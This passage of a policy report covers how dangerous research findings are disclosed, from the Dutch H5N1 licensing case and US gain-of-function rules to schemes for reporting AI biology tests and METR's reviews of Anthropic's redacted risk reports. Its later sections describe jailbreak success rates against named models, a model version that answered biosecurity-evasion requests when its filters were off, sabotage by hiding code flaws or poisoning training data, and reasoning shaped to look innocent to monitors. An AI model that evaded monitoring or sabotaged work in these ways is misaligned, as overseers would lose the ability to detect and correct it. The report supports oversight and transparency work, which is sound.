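Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. The regulation exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the study went beyond known methods because it had selected and described the genetic changes needed to make the virus transmissible, and that *Science*'s willingness to publish it was a sign of its novelty. The WHO's experts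 in Geneva had thought otherwise. The court also held that making an airborne virus was a practical aim. It said researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because then any scientist could avoid the rule by claiming the exemption.

In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding whether the exemptions applied. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it, so the court held that he had suffered no damage and had no case. In ministers' view, this left the export rules intact. Van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, told The Trench that most people still thought researchers needed a licence. Anyone who disagreed would have to go to court before applying for one.

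Neither court said whether a scientist would need a licence to publish in a European journal that people elsewhere could read online. It was just as unclear whether a conference talk would need one. Fouchier had announced his first results at a meeting in Malta, months before anyone mentioned a licence.

In a letter printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), ministers acknowledged that export licensing, their only legal means of preventing publication, came at the end of a project, too late for an early assessment of risk. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a separate advisory committee that researchers could consult from the start. The ministers declined to create one, preferring to rely on the institutions' own safety officers and the foreign ministry's experts. Van der Bruggen objected that the government offices advising researchers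 were not independent.

Enemark objects that the regulation forced a choice between censorship and full publication. He proposes a third kind of permit, which would let a researcher send the complete findings to named recipients. This resembles the restricted access that American officials failed to improvise in 2012, but the procedure would be in place before anyone needed it.

### Four projects in eight years

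The American funding pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a new framework. It covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are pathogens that were already likely to spread widely and cause serious disease before researchers made them more transmissible or more virulent. Before HHS funded such work, a department-level group judged it against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the researchers could respond to an accident. The proposal also needed a risk mitigation plan similar to those for DURC. The group's advice was not binding, as The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported, and the group saw only the projects that funding agencies sent it.

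The panel had received only four referrals by July 2025, all from NIH, according to *High Risk Research* (GAO, 2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Researchers changed three of the projects or removed parts of them to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, had reported that the panel let almost all the experiments through unchanged. The audit is the better source because it drew on HHS's own published account of each project.

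Those four decisions show that early review can prevent risks that late redaction cannot. Reviewers could remove a dangerous step from an experiment before anyone carried it out, or refuse to fund the experiment. If that worked, there was no virus to escape and no method to keep secret, and nobody had to decide which foreign scientists could read it.

Four is still strikingly few. NIH officials told GAO that the agency typically supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the DURC list. Most of these would not have met the framework's narrower definition, so the comparison doesn't prove that NIH missed anything. The count may also leave out some of the framework's influence, because when an NIH committee found that a proposal needed department-level review, the researchers could drop or change the risky part instead. But GAO's 2023 audit found that HHS had no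 clear standard for when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", which was the test for sending a project to the group. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether referrals were rare because the research was rare or because NIH read the test narrowly.

The public could not learn much about the reviewers either. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS tell the public more about the reviewers' expertise, the make-up of the group, and how it applied its criteria. By December 2025 HHS had not done so. Its website described the four reviews in general terms. For two of the projects, for example, it reported that the group had recommended changes but found no safer way to answer the same scientific question. The website did not give the reasoning behind that conclusion, so other scientists could not challenge it.

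The public saw even less of the larger DURC programme. Agencies regularly told the White House how many projects they had identified, what the risks were and how researchers were reducing them, but they did not publish this information. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they kept their review results private because nothing required them to publish. Officials at two other HHS agencies supported publishing totals, including how many proposals the agencies had turned down because of the risk. One of those agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cautioned that some details might be proprietary or sensitive.

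A yearly total of rejected proposals seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. A separate federal programme that regulates the most dangerous pathogens already publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies each year. Much of the secrecy around the reviews therefore had little to do with information hazards. GAO recommended in January 2026 that HHS publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risks and the number of projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open about such work once a new policy was in place.

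The NSABB's draft report on the framework raised concerns similar to GAO's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. Between them, the two reviews called for clearer language, a more open process and oversight of privately funded research.

Even with more openness, early reviewers would still have to predict what an experiment will produce. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct and, according to van der Bruggen, used the code when he began the H5N1 project. He and his team were still surprised when the virus became transmissible through the air. Predicting the benefits is no easier. GAO interviewed eight experts about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and they split evenly over whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. If experts can't agree on the benefits of finished work, a committee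 reading a proposal can only guess at them. Some projects will pass review and still produce a result that someone has to decide whether to publish.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House science office combined the rules on dual-use research of concern and on enhanced pandemic pathogens into a single policy. The policy was meant to clarify which experiments needed the tougher review, but according to *Reason*, agencies such as NIH would still have decided which of their own projects qualified. Institutions prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains.

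The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. The government missed its deadline for a new policy by more than ten months, and the suspension stayed in place throughout. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the suspension had halted 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

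The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 28, 2026, and superseded the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The government will no longer fund research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the list of 15 agents is gone. The definition of negative consequences expressly includes information hazards, so reviewers can count the spread of dangerous knowledge as a harm in itself. Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list.

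A single independent review body must advise the funding agency whether a project that might fall under the ban does so. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals qualify, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. That partly fixes a weakness of the 2017 framework, whose reviewers had to rely on funding agencies to send them the right projects. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

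The policy has much less to do with publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and whether their institution reviewed the work. A project's risk plan can include telling a publisher about the work before submitting the manuscript, and the policy encourages journals to consider stricter review of such papers. It does not mention redaction. This makes sense if the ban stops every dangerous experiment, but some results will be unexpected, as Fouchier's were. A researcher who unexpectedly produces a prohibited result must stop work and report it within 24 hours. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The policy has no procedure for deciding whether to publish an existing dangerous finding or who should see it.

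The policy's terms would make the new review body more open than the old one. The body must report to the public every year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive security information and business secrets. It must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, though the policy does not specify that the names will be public. The body was due to be set up by October 2026, and the agencies' detailed guidance was due by mid-November. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

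Scientists disagree about whether the new rules are an improvement. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter control, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice.

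Lipsitch's worry follows from dropping the list. Researchers could look up the 15 agents and know where a project stood, although the list left out the coronaviruses that later caused so much concern. The new definition can cover any pathogen, but it requires researchers to judge in advance what might have serious consequences for society, and they risk losing their funding if they get it wrong.

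Like every American policy since 2012, the ban works mainly through federal funding. Institutions that receive federal money must also report their privately funded research of this kind, but the government treats those reports as confidential business information where appropriate. Companies that take no federal money can choose whether to follow the rules, and the policy states that stopping all such research would require a new law.

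## Two published schemes for reporting biology tests on AI models

The American rules on dual-use research never settled who should see a dangerous finding, and AI developers face that question with every new model they test. Two groups proposed general answers in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum sorted the contents of a biology test report into three tiers according to who should see them. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist of what developers should include about chemical and biological tests in their public model reports.

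Both schemes are voluntary, but they have opposite defaults. The Forum would share a detail more widely only when experts are highly confident that doing so would create no information or attention hazard. Under STREAM, developers should publish unless they have a specific reason not to.

### The Forum's three tiers

The Forum based its tiers on discussions with its member firms and outside experts. An asterisk in the table marks an item that can move to another tier depending on the test results.

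| Who may see it | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question; the general field of biology; the method in outline; full methods and results for public benchmarks; the participants' expertise; the models tested\*; example tasks\*; how the testers analysed the data\*; the main findings\*; the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Complete threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; how the testers strengthened the model\* |
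| Those responsible for controlling the model's risks | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; details of its training data; private datasets |

The public tier gives readers most of what they need to judge a test roughly. If a developer uses its own unpublished questions, the Forum wants it to publish one with the hazardous details removed, such as the name of the virus. The Forum also wants the main findings to include the model's accuracy, the overall level of risk with and without safeguards, and the scores of any people who took part.

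A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what help they would need from AI. The Forum reserves complete threat models for trusted networks, which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and go-betweens such as the Forum. It has no procedure for admitting or removing members of these networks. In 2012, American officials could not answer several questions, including who qualifies.

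The most private tier includes both hazardous information and trade secrets. The Forum cites the risk of misuse and "proprietary concerns" as reasons to keep training data private, though it suggests developers might disclose that they left out certain material, such as virology.

Eight of the Forum's 18 items can change tier once the results are known. A developer should normally name the models it tested, but the Forum warns against drawing attention to one that readily gives dangerous answers and has weak safeguards. Developers should withhold from the public any example tasks that contain hazardous information and any details of the analysis that spell out an ability useful for misuse. A finding that confirms a new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish, and a developer should fix a weakness in a model before publishing a finding that exposes it. Information about weaknesses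 can also become less restricted. Trusted networks may be told that someone has found a way to exploit a model, provided the report doesn't identify the model or the method.

The Forum gives conflicting advice on naming models that are already public. In one passage it says that a developer should name such a model, even if this increases the hazard, because outside security experts can then help to fix the problem. In another it says that developers should not identify a model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

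### How testers strengthened the model

The sharpest disagreement was over model enhancements, the methods testers use to improve a model's performance, such as scaffolding or extra training. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted these methods to be public, partly so that other researchers could reproduce the results. Because the experts didn't agree and attackers might use the methods too, the Forum put the details in the trusted tier. The public could still learn general principles, such as that the model used tools, and the number of hours spent.

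The number of hours a team worked is a poor substitute. Publishing a figure of 200 hours wouldn't help an attacker, but readers would learn little from it, because a skilled team may achieve more in a week than an unskilled team does in months.

McCaslin and colleagues want much more. To earn any credit, a developer must list its methods, including how it prompted the model, how it generated and selected answers, and whether the model had tools or scaffolding. For full credit, it must describe them in detail, including the limits on time or computing, the data for any extra training and, if possible, example prompts. They point out that one such method can raise a model's score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model.

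The hazard varies greatly between methods. Attackers would try having a model search scientific papers even if no report mentioned it, but a prompt that gets a model to write out a dangerous procedure is almost as sensitive as the procedure. The Forum's tiers put both in the same category, unless the developer describes the method vaguely enough for it to count as a general principle.

### Fuller reports for reassuring results

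Some experts told the Forum that developers should be more open about every item when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model without such a capability produces few answers worth hiding, and outsiders should be able to check a claim that developers use to argue that a model is safe. But if a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk.

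This makes sense as a way to limit hazards, because a strong model's instructions are more likely to work than a weak model's. But the public then learns least when the risk is highest. A developer that announces that its model has crossed a threshold and releases it anyway is asking people to trust its safeguards, and they need more evidence for that than for the release of a harmless model. Anyone who knows the Forum's guidance can also guess from a thin report that the testers found something.

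Reporting a reassuring result in full has its own danger, because a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a developer publishes sensitive tasks and methods because its model scored low, and someone gets a much higher score from the same model a few months later, it is too late to withdraw the details.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by withholding only what could help an attacker. The number of questions and the graders' qualifications are no more sensitive after an alarming result, even though the transcripts are more dangerous. The Forum's wording allows for this, but its only example of what the public would still receive is the overall level of risk.

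The distinction between reassuring and alarming results has also become hard to apply. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models have now passed their companies' first biological thresholds, so their reports contain an alarming conclusion about one threshold and a reassuring one about the next. The Forum's guidance doesn't cover this combination. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos 5.1 despite the alarming conclusion.

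That openness lets outsiders examine the company's judgement. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* looks at how Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold. The reviewers knew of no automated test for that threshold newer than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026, about four months before it published the Mythos 5.1 system card. They could trace the tests' history only because Anthropic describes its tests in its system cards.

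### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and colleagues released STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks and includes only preliminary advice on uplift studies.

| Category | Criteria | What the model report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would be strong evidence either way, and an example question with its answer |
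| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far the graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers pushed it |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
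| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how soon it expects models to improve, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so a typical test doesn't have to meet them all. For example, three apply to human graders and three to AI graders, and a multiple-choice test doesn't have to meet any of those six.

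Each criterion has a minimum and a higher standard for full credit. For a comparison with human experts, a report earns half a point if it states how many people took part and their qualifications. To earn the full point, it must also explain how the developer recruited them and disclose anything likely to have skewed the sample. A report that misses part of the minimum usually gets nothing for that criterion, even if it includes some of the extra detail.

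McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, though they award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. Only the model report counts, so if a benchmark's creators published human scores in their own paper, the developer must repeat them. Outsiders can use the criteria to grade developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring, with the standard.

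A high grade means that a report is informative, not that the test is good or the model safe. A developer could earn full marks by honestly describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because readers can then see that the test is poor. They also concede that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has ignored a requirement that applies only in certain circumstances.

The criteria on interpreting results cover some of the most useful and least hazardous information in the scheme. One covers how long the safety staff had to consider the results before release, because developers have sometimes allowed only hours or days. Any statement meets the minimum, and a rough figure earns full credit. Another covers internal disagreement. In the invented example, three of eight safety team members dispute the risk rating, and the developer explains what each of them thought and how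 it responded. Such information would be of no use to an attacker, but the Forum's public tier doesn't include it.

### Statements from outsiders in place of details

Under STREAM, developers can use attestation instead of publishing hazardous details. They give the details to an independent body, which might be a government AI security institute. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the details most likely to need this treatment include methods of getting past safeguards and of strengthening the model. Developers may also use attestation for anything else they reasonably believe they should not publish.

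Under the Forum's scheme, trusted experts receive sensitive details but do not have to tell the public anything. Attestation requires the recipient to report publicly, which gives the public some evidence about what the developer withheld.

The strength of an outside body's statement as evidence depends on what the body confirms. It might confirm only that it received a document, or that it read the methods and found them adequate. STREAM's general rule calls for a statement "relevant to this information", which could mean either. The standard is clearer about attempts to strengthen a model, where McCaslin and colleagues want the outside body to vouch that the attempts were rigorous.

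Four of STREAM's eight authors worked for METR or SecureBio, which both test models independently and could supply such statements. These four therefore have a stake in the idea, but they also have direct experience of the work. METR has since reviewed redacted risk reports for Anthropic.

Outside testers depend on developers for early access to models, which could discourage them from publishing bad news. SecureBio ends its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity and saying it looks forward to more work with developers. But in this case SecureBio still published an unflattering result. The model refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models on the same test refused more than 90%.

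### Results with and without safeguards

Both schemes call for results with and without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this. Results without safeguards estimate how much harm someone could do after getting around them, by tricking the model into answering, retraining it or stealing it. Results with safeguards show how well they hold up against the attacks testers tried, though a new attack may still succeed.

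A developer needs both results to decide how to release a model. If the model lacks dangerous abilities and refuses harmful requests, Bowen and colleagues think the developer can probably release it even in a form that anyone can download and modify. If it lacks the abilities but answers harmful requests, it may be safe for now, but its safeguards are not ready for a stronger model. If it has the abilities but reliably refuses, it may be safe on the developer's own servers, provided nobody can steal it or get around its safeguards. If it has the abilities and answers harmful requests, the developer should strengthen its safeguards before any release.

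They illustrated this with four models from 2024. To measure knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. To measure safeguards, they turned questions from that set into dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, so they would have looked equally risky on that measure alone, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% on knowledge. Refusal rates alone would not have shown that o1 would be more dangerous if stolen.

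The example shows how one number can mislead readers, but thirty-nine requests are too few to measure safeguards precisely. The verdicts also depended on the researchers' limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, calls arbitrary. With a knowledge limit of 80%, none of the four models would have counted as dangerous.

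Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards in place and for versions that seldom refused. Anthropic had concentrated on models that seldom refused, and Google on models with safeguards. Meta had summarized its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which didn't make clear whether the tested model had safeguards.

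One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument that its model is safe. For example, if the model can't help make a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help people prepare for later models and for safeguards that fail. Another objection is that a developer may have to create a version of the model without safeguards just for the test, and someone might steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can control that risk.

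Removing safeguards also doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training to stop it refusing had made it less capable. A reader who assumes the score without safeguards is the worst case could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

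Developers could report both kinds of result without publishing everything about them. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers at least tell the public whether a model crossed each capability threshold. If more detail would be dangerous, the developer would give its full methods and results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. This goes further than attestation because the institute would write the public account rather than just comment on what the developer had left out. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also called for a comparison of risk with and without safeguards.

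### OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The company rated both models High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). High is below Critical, the company's more serious threshold. The system card is therefore a good example of how much a developer may publish after an alarming result.

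The Forum's guidance would have allowed OpenAI to publish little beyond that rating, but the system card's discussion of biological capabilities runs to 16 pages, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess the High threshold from those for Critical, and puts additional assessments under their own heading. This meets part of STREAM's demand that developers connect their evidence to their conclusions. The card also has sections on threat models and safeguards.

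Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two of its new tests, Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench. The table compares these descriptions with items that both the Forum and STREAM would make public.

| Item both schemes would publish | Bio-Probe | EUREKA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support | Whether a model can develop new methods in computational biology |
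| Size of the test | 21 experimental results | Tasks in five areas, number not given |
| How the testers calculate results | Not given | Accuracy on unseen results, with novelty graded separately |
| Example question | Not given | Not given |
| Model's score | Not given | Not given |

Turner was quoting descriptions of the tests, so OpenAI may give the missing items elsewhere in the card. None of them looks very hazardous in itself. The strongest reason to leave out an example from Bio-Probe is that the test uses results that seven academics have not yet published. Printing one would also make one of only 21 questions unusable in later tests, but OpenAI could avoid both problems by inventing a similar question. With so few questions, a few lucky predictions could noticeably change the score, which makes the measure of uncertainty that STREAM requires especially important.

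STREAM would require more detail about EUREKA-Bench. People can reasonably disagree about whether a method is novel, so a reader needs to know who or what graded it, under what instructions, and how closely the grades matched those of other graders. The description Turner quotes leaves this out. It does link the test to misuse in general terms, saying that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. OpenAI also calls both tests exploratory. This matters because, under STREAM, a developer need not state which scores would indicate danger if it makes clear that a test is not central to its safety assessment.

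The card also describes a test in which Sequitur Research, an outside organisation, measured how much simulated laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do on its own. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones and design checks on its results. The Forum wants this kind of example task made public, one that shows concretely what the testers asked for but contains nothing hazardous.

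Another outside test of the same model shows why testing without safeguards matters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that versions with all the planned safeguards consistently refused to help with evading biosecurity screening. But an early version rarely refused when its separate biological filters were switched off. A post-mitigation test alone would have missed this because the filters hid it, and the model would rarely have refused an attacker who got past them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

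SecureBio published its summary on December 2, after the repair, as the Forum recommends for weaknesses in a model. Readers can also see from its dates how long OpenAI had to consider the findings. SecureBio delivered preliminary results on October 30 and its final report on November 13, four days before release. Under STREAM, nothing in the summary counts towards OpenAI's grade unless the company repeats it in the system card. That rule saves readers from searching scattered documents, but it can also make a model look less open to scrutiny than it is.

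### Public scores and private questions

Some organisations publish scores for named models but keep the test questions private. Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by early December 2026, withholds them so that they don't end up in training data. One of its benchmarks measures how often an attack gets a model to help with biological weapons despite its safeguards. Attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

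These figures let anyone compare models without learning how to attack them. But readers who can't see the questions have to trust Gray Swan about how hard the attacks were and whether the answers would have helped an attacker. Both the Forum and STREAM would ask for at least one example with the hazardous parts removed.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. In November 2026 it tested 24 models this way and named the hardest to break, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, and the easiest, where 11.4% did. The Forum warns against drawing this kind of attention to vulnerable models, since an attacker could use the ranking to choose one. But an attacker could also find a weak model by trying several, while customers and regulators who want safer models have few other ways to compare them. For models already on the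 market, the Forum's exception seems better than its warning, as long as the attacks themselves stay private.

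## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and METR's reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a long-running example of attestation. Since October 2025, METR has read unpublished versions of these reports and published its conclusions. Anthropic showed METR more and more over the following year. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and disclosed that the company had removed most of the important evidence.

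### Small redactions in a pilot report

Anthropic's pilot risk report covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a flaw in code or poisoning a future model's training data. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. A small team at METR began reviewing the draft and its proposed redactions on August 20, 2025.

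METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four questions about the redactions: what kind of material Anthropic had cut and how much, whether its reasons were convincing, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest in openness, and whether any of the cuts bore on METR's own disagreements with the report's argument.

The redactions were small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that all of this fell under the company's two stated reasons for redacting, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and found the redactions justified on balance. It thought publishing the missing details would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

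METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers did not have to wonder whether the company had made other cuts without disclosing them.

One group of redactions did affect the argument. Anthropic needed to show that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7. Its evidence included an estimate of effective compute, which is the amount of computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic redacted the estimate but, at METR's suggestion, told readers that METR had received one. METR could not directly verify the figure, so readers had to trust METR, which in turn had to trust Anthropic.

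METR's questions were more valuable than its verdict on the redactions. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was, which mattered because staff read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A member of the public could not have prompted that correction, even by reading an unredacted draft.

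Anthropic's answers to the checklist stayed private. METR got permission to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could examine METR's review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information and would not seek to approve the conclusions. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues with Anthropic's report. The final version raised three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but the public learned only how many issues the earlier draft had raised, not what most of them were.

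### Evidence left out instead of redacted

In March 2026, METR again read the redacted passages when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its next review, in May, raised a different difficulty and covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research and development, meaning AI doing research with little or no human help. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe in this way.

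This time METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its own research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how employees used the model. Anthropic published a summary of the survey results. METR saw some of the underlying evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

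METR's questions about redactions don't cover evidence that a company never included in its report, because omitting it leaves no redaction to mark. A developer could even reduce its redactions to zero by writing a vaguer report, so counting redactions is a poor way to measure openness. There is no sign that Anthropic wrote vaguely to avoid redactions.

The survey shows why the missing evidence mattered. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse questions and a flawed framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, a small error that a reader with only the summary could not have found. METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked a possibility between no automation and full automation, in which AI greatly speeds up research that people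 still direct.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the risk report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating an important field.

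METR handled revisions better this time. Anthropic planned to update its report in response to METR's feedback, so METR published two reviews, one of the text it first received and one that accounted for the expected changes. It recommended the first review. Readers could therefore see what errors Anthropic's report contained before METR reviewed it.

That spring METR also examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It stated at the top that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This statement reveals no secrets and tells readers how far they can rely on the published text.

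### The August 2026 report

The introduction to Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the scope of redactions and transparency among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report. That October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave the same two general reasons for secrecy as it had in 2025, and cited details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information.

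The public version was long and often unflattering to the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had at first been sceptical of these reports but now thought he had been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things when it did not have to. This was on the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

On October 20 METR published a review that partly tested this condition. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm.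 They thought Anthropic's safeguards and training contributed much less, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In 2025 METR had judged that readers lost little through the redactions, but in this case the public version was more reassuring about safety than the internal one. Examples of what monitoring misses may help someone evade it, so Anthropic could have had a good reason to withhold them. It could still have told readers that the missing examples raised concerns about its monitoring.

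### From visitor to insider

The terms of the October 20 review let Anthropic veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor wording changes and clarifications that didn't alter its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, since the review was critical. But knowing that a company can veto a review can still influence what the reviewer writes, and if a company did block one, the public might not hear of it.

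The results of METR's September tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared in Anthropic's own system card. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests itself.

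On October 15 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement, in which it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the six team members received company hardware and workspace. They could use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic would have no veto over publishing their risk analysis.

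Anthropic presented this as a way to be publicly accountable when it can't publish everything. It gives outsiders deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

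The table compares four of METR's reviews.

| Review | What METR drew on | Anthropic's power over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers, interviews | Examined it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement; changed nothing |
| Tests of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests | Could edit the text, which METR then approved |
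| Misalignment section of the August report, October 20, 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 5, 2026 | Extensive internal data, documents and interviews | Could redact any non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

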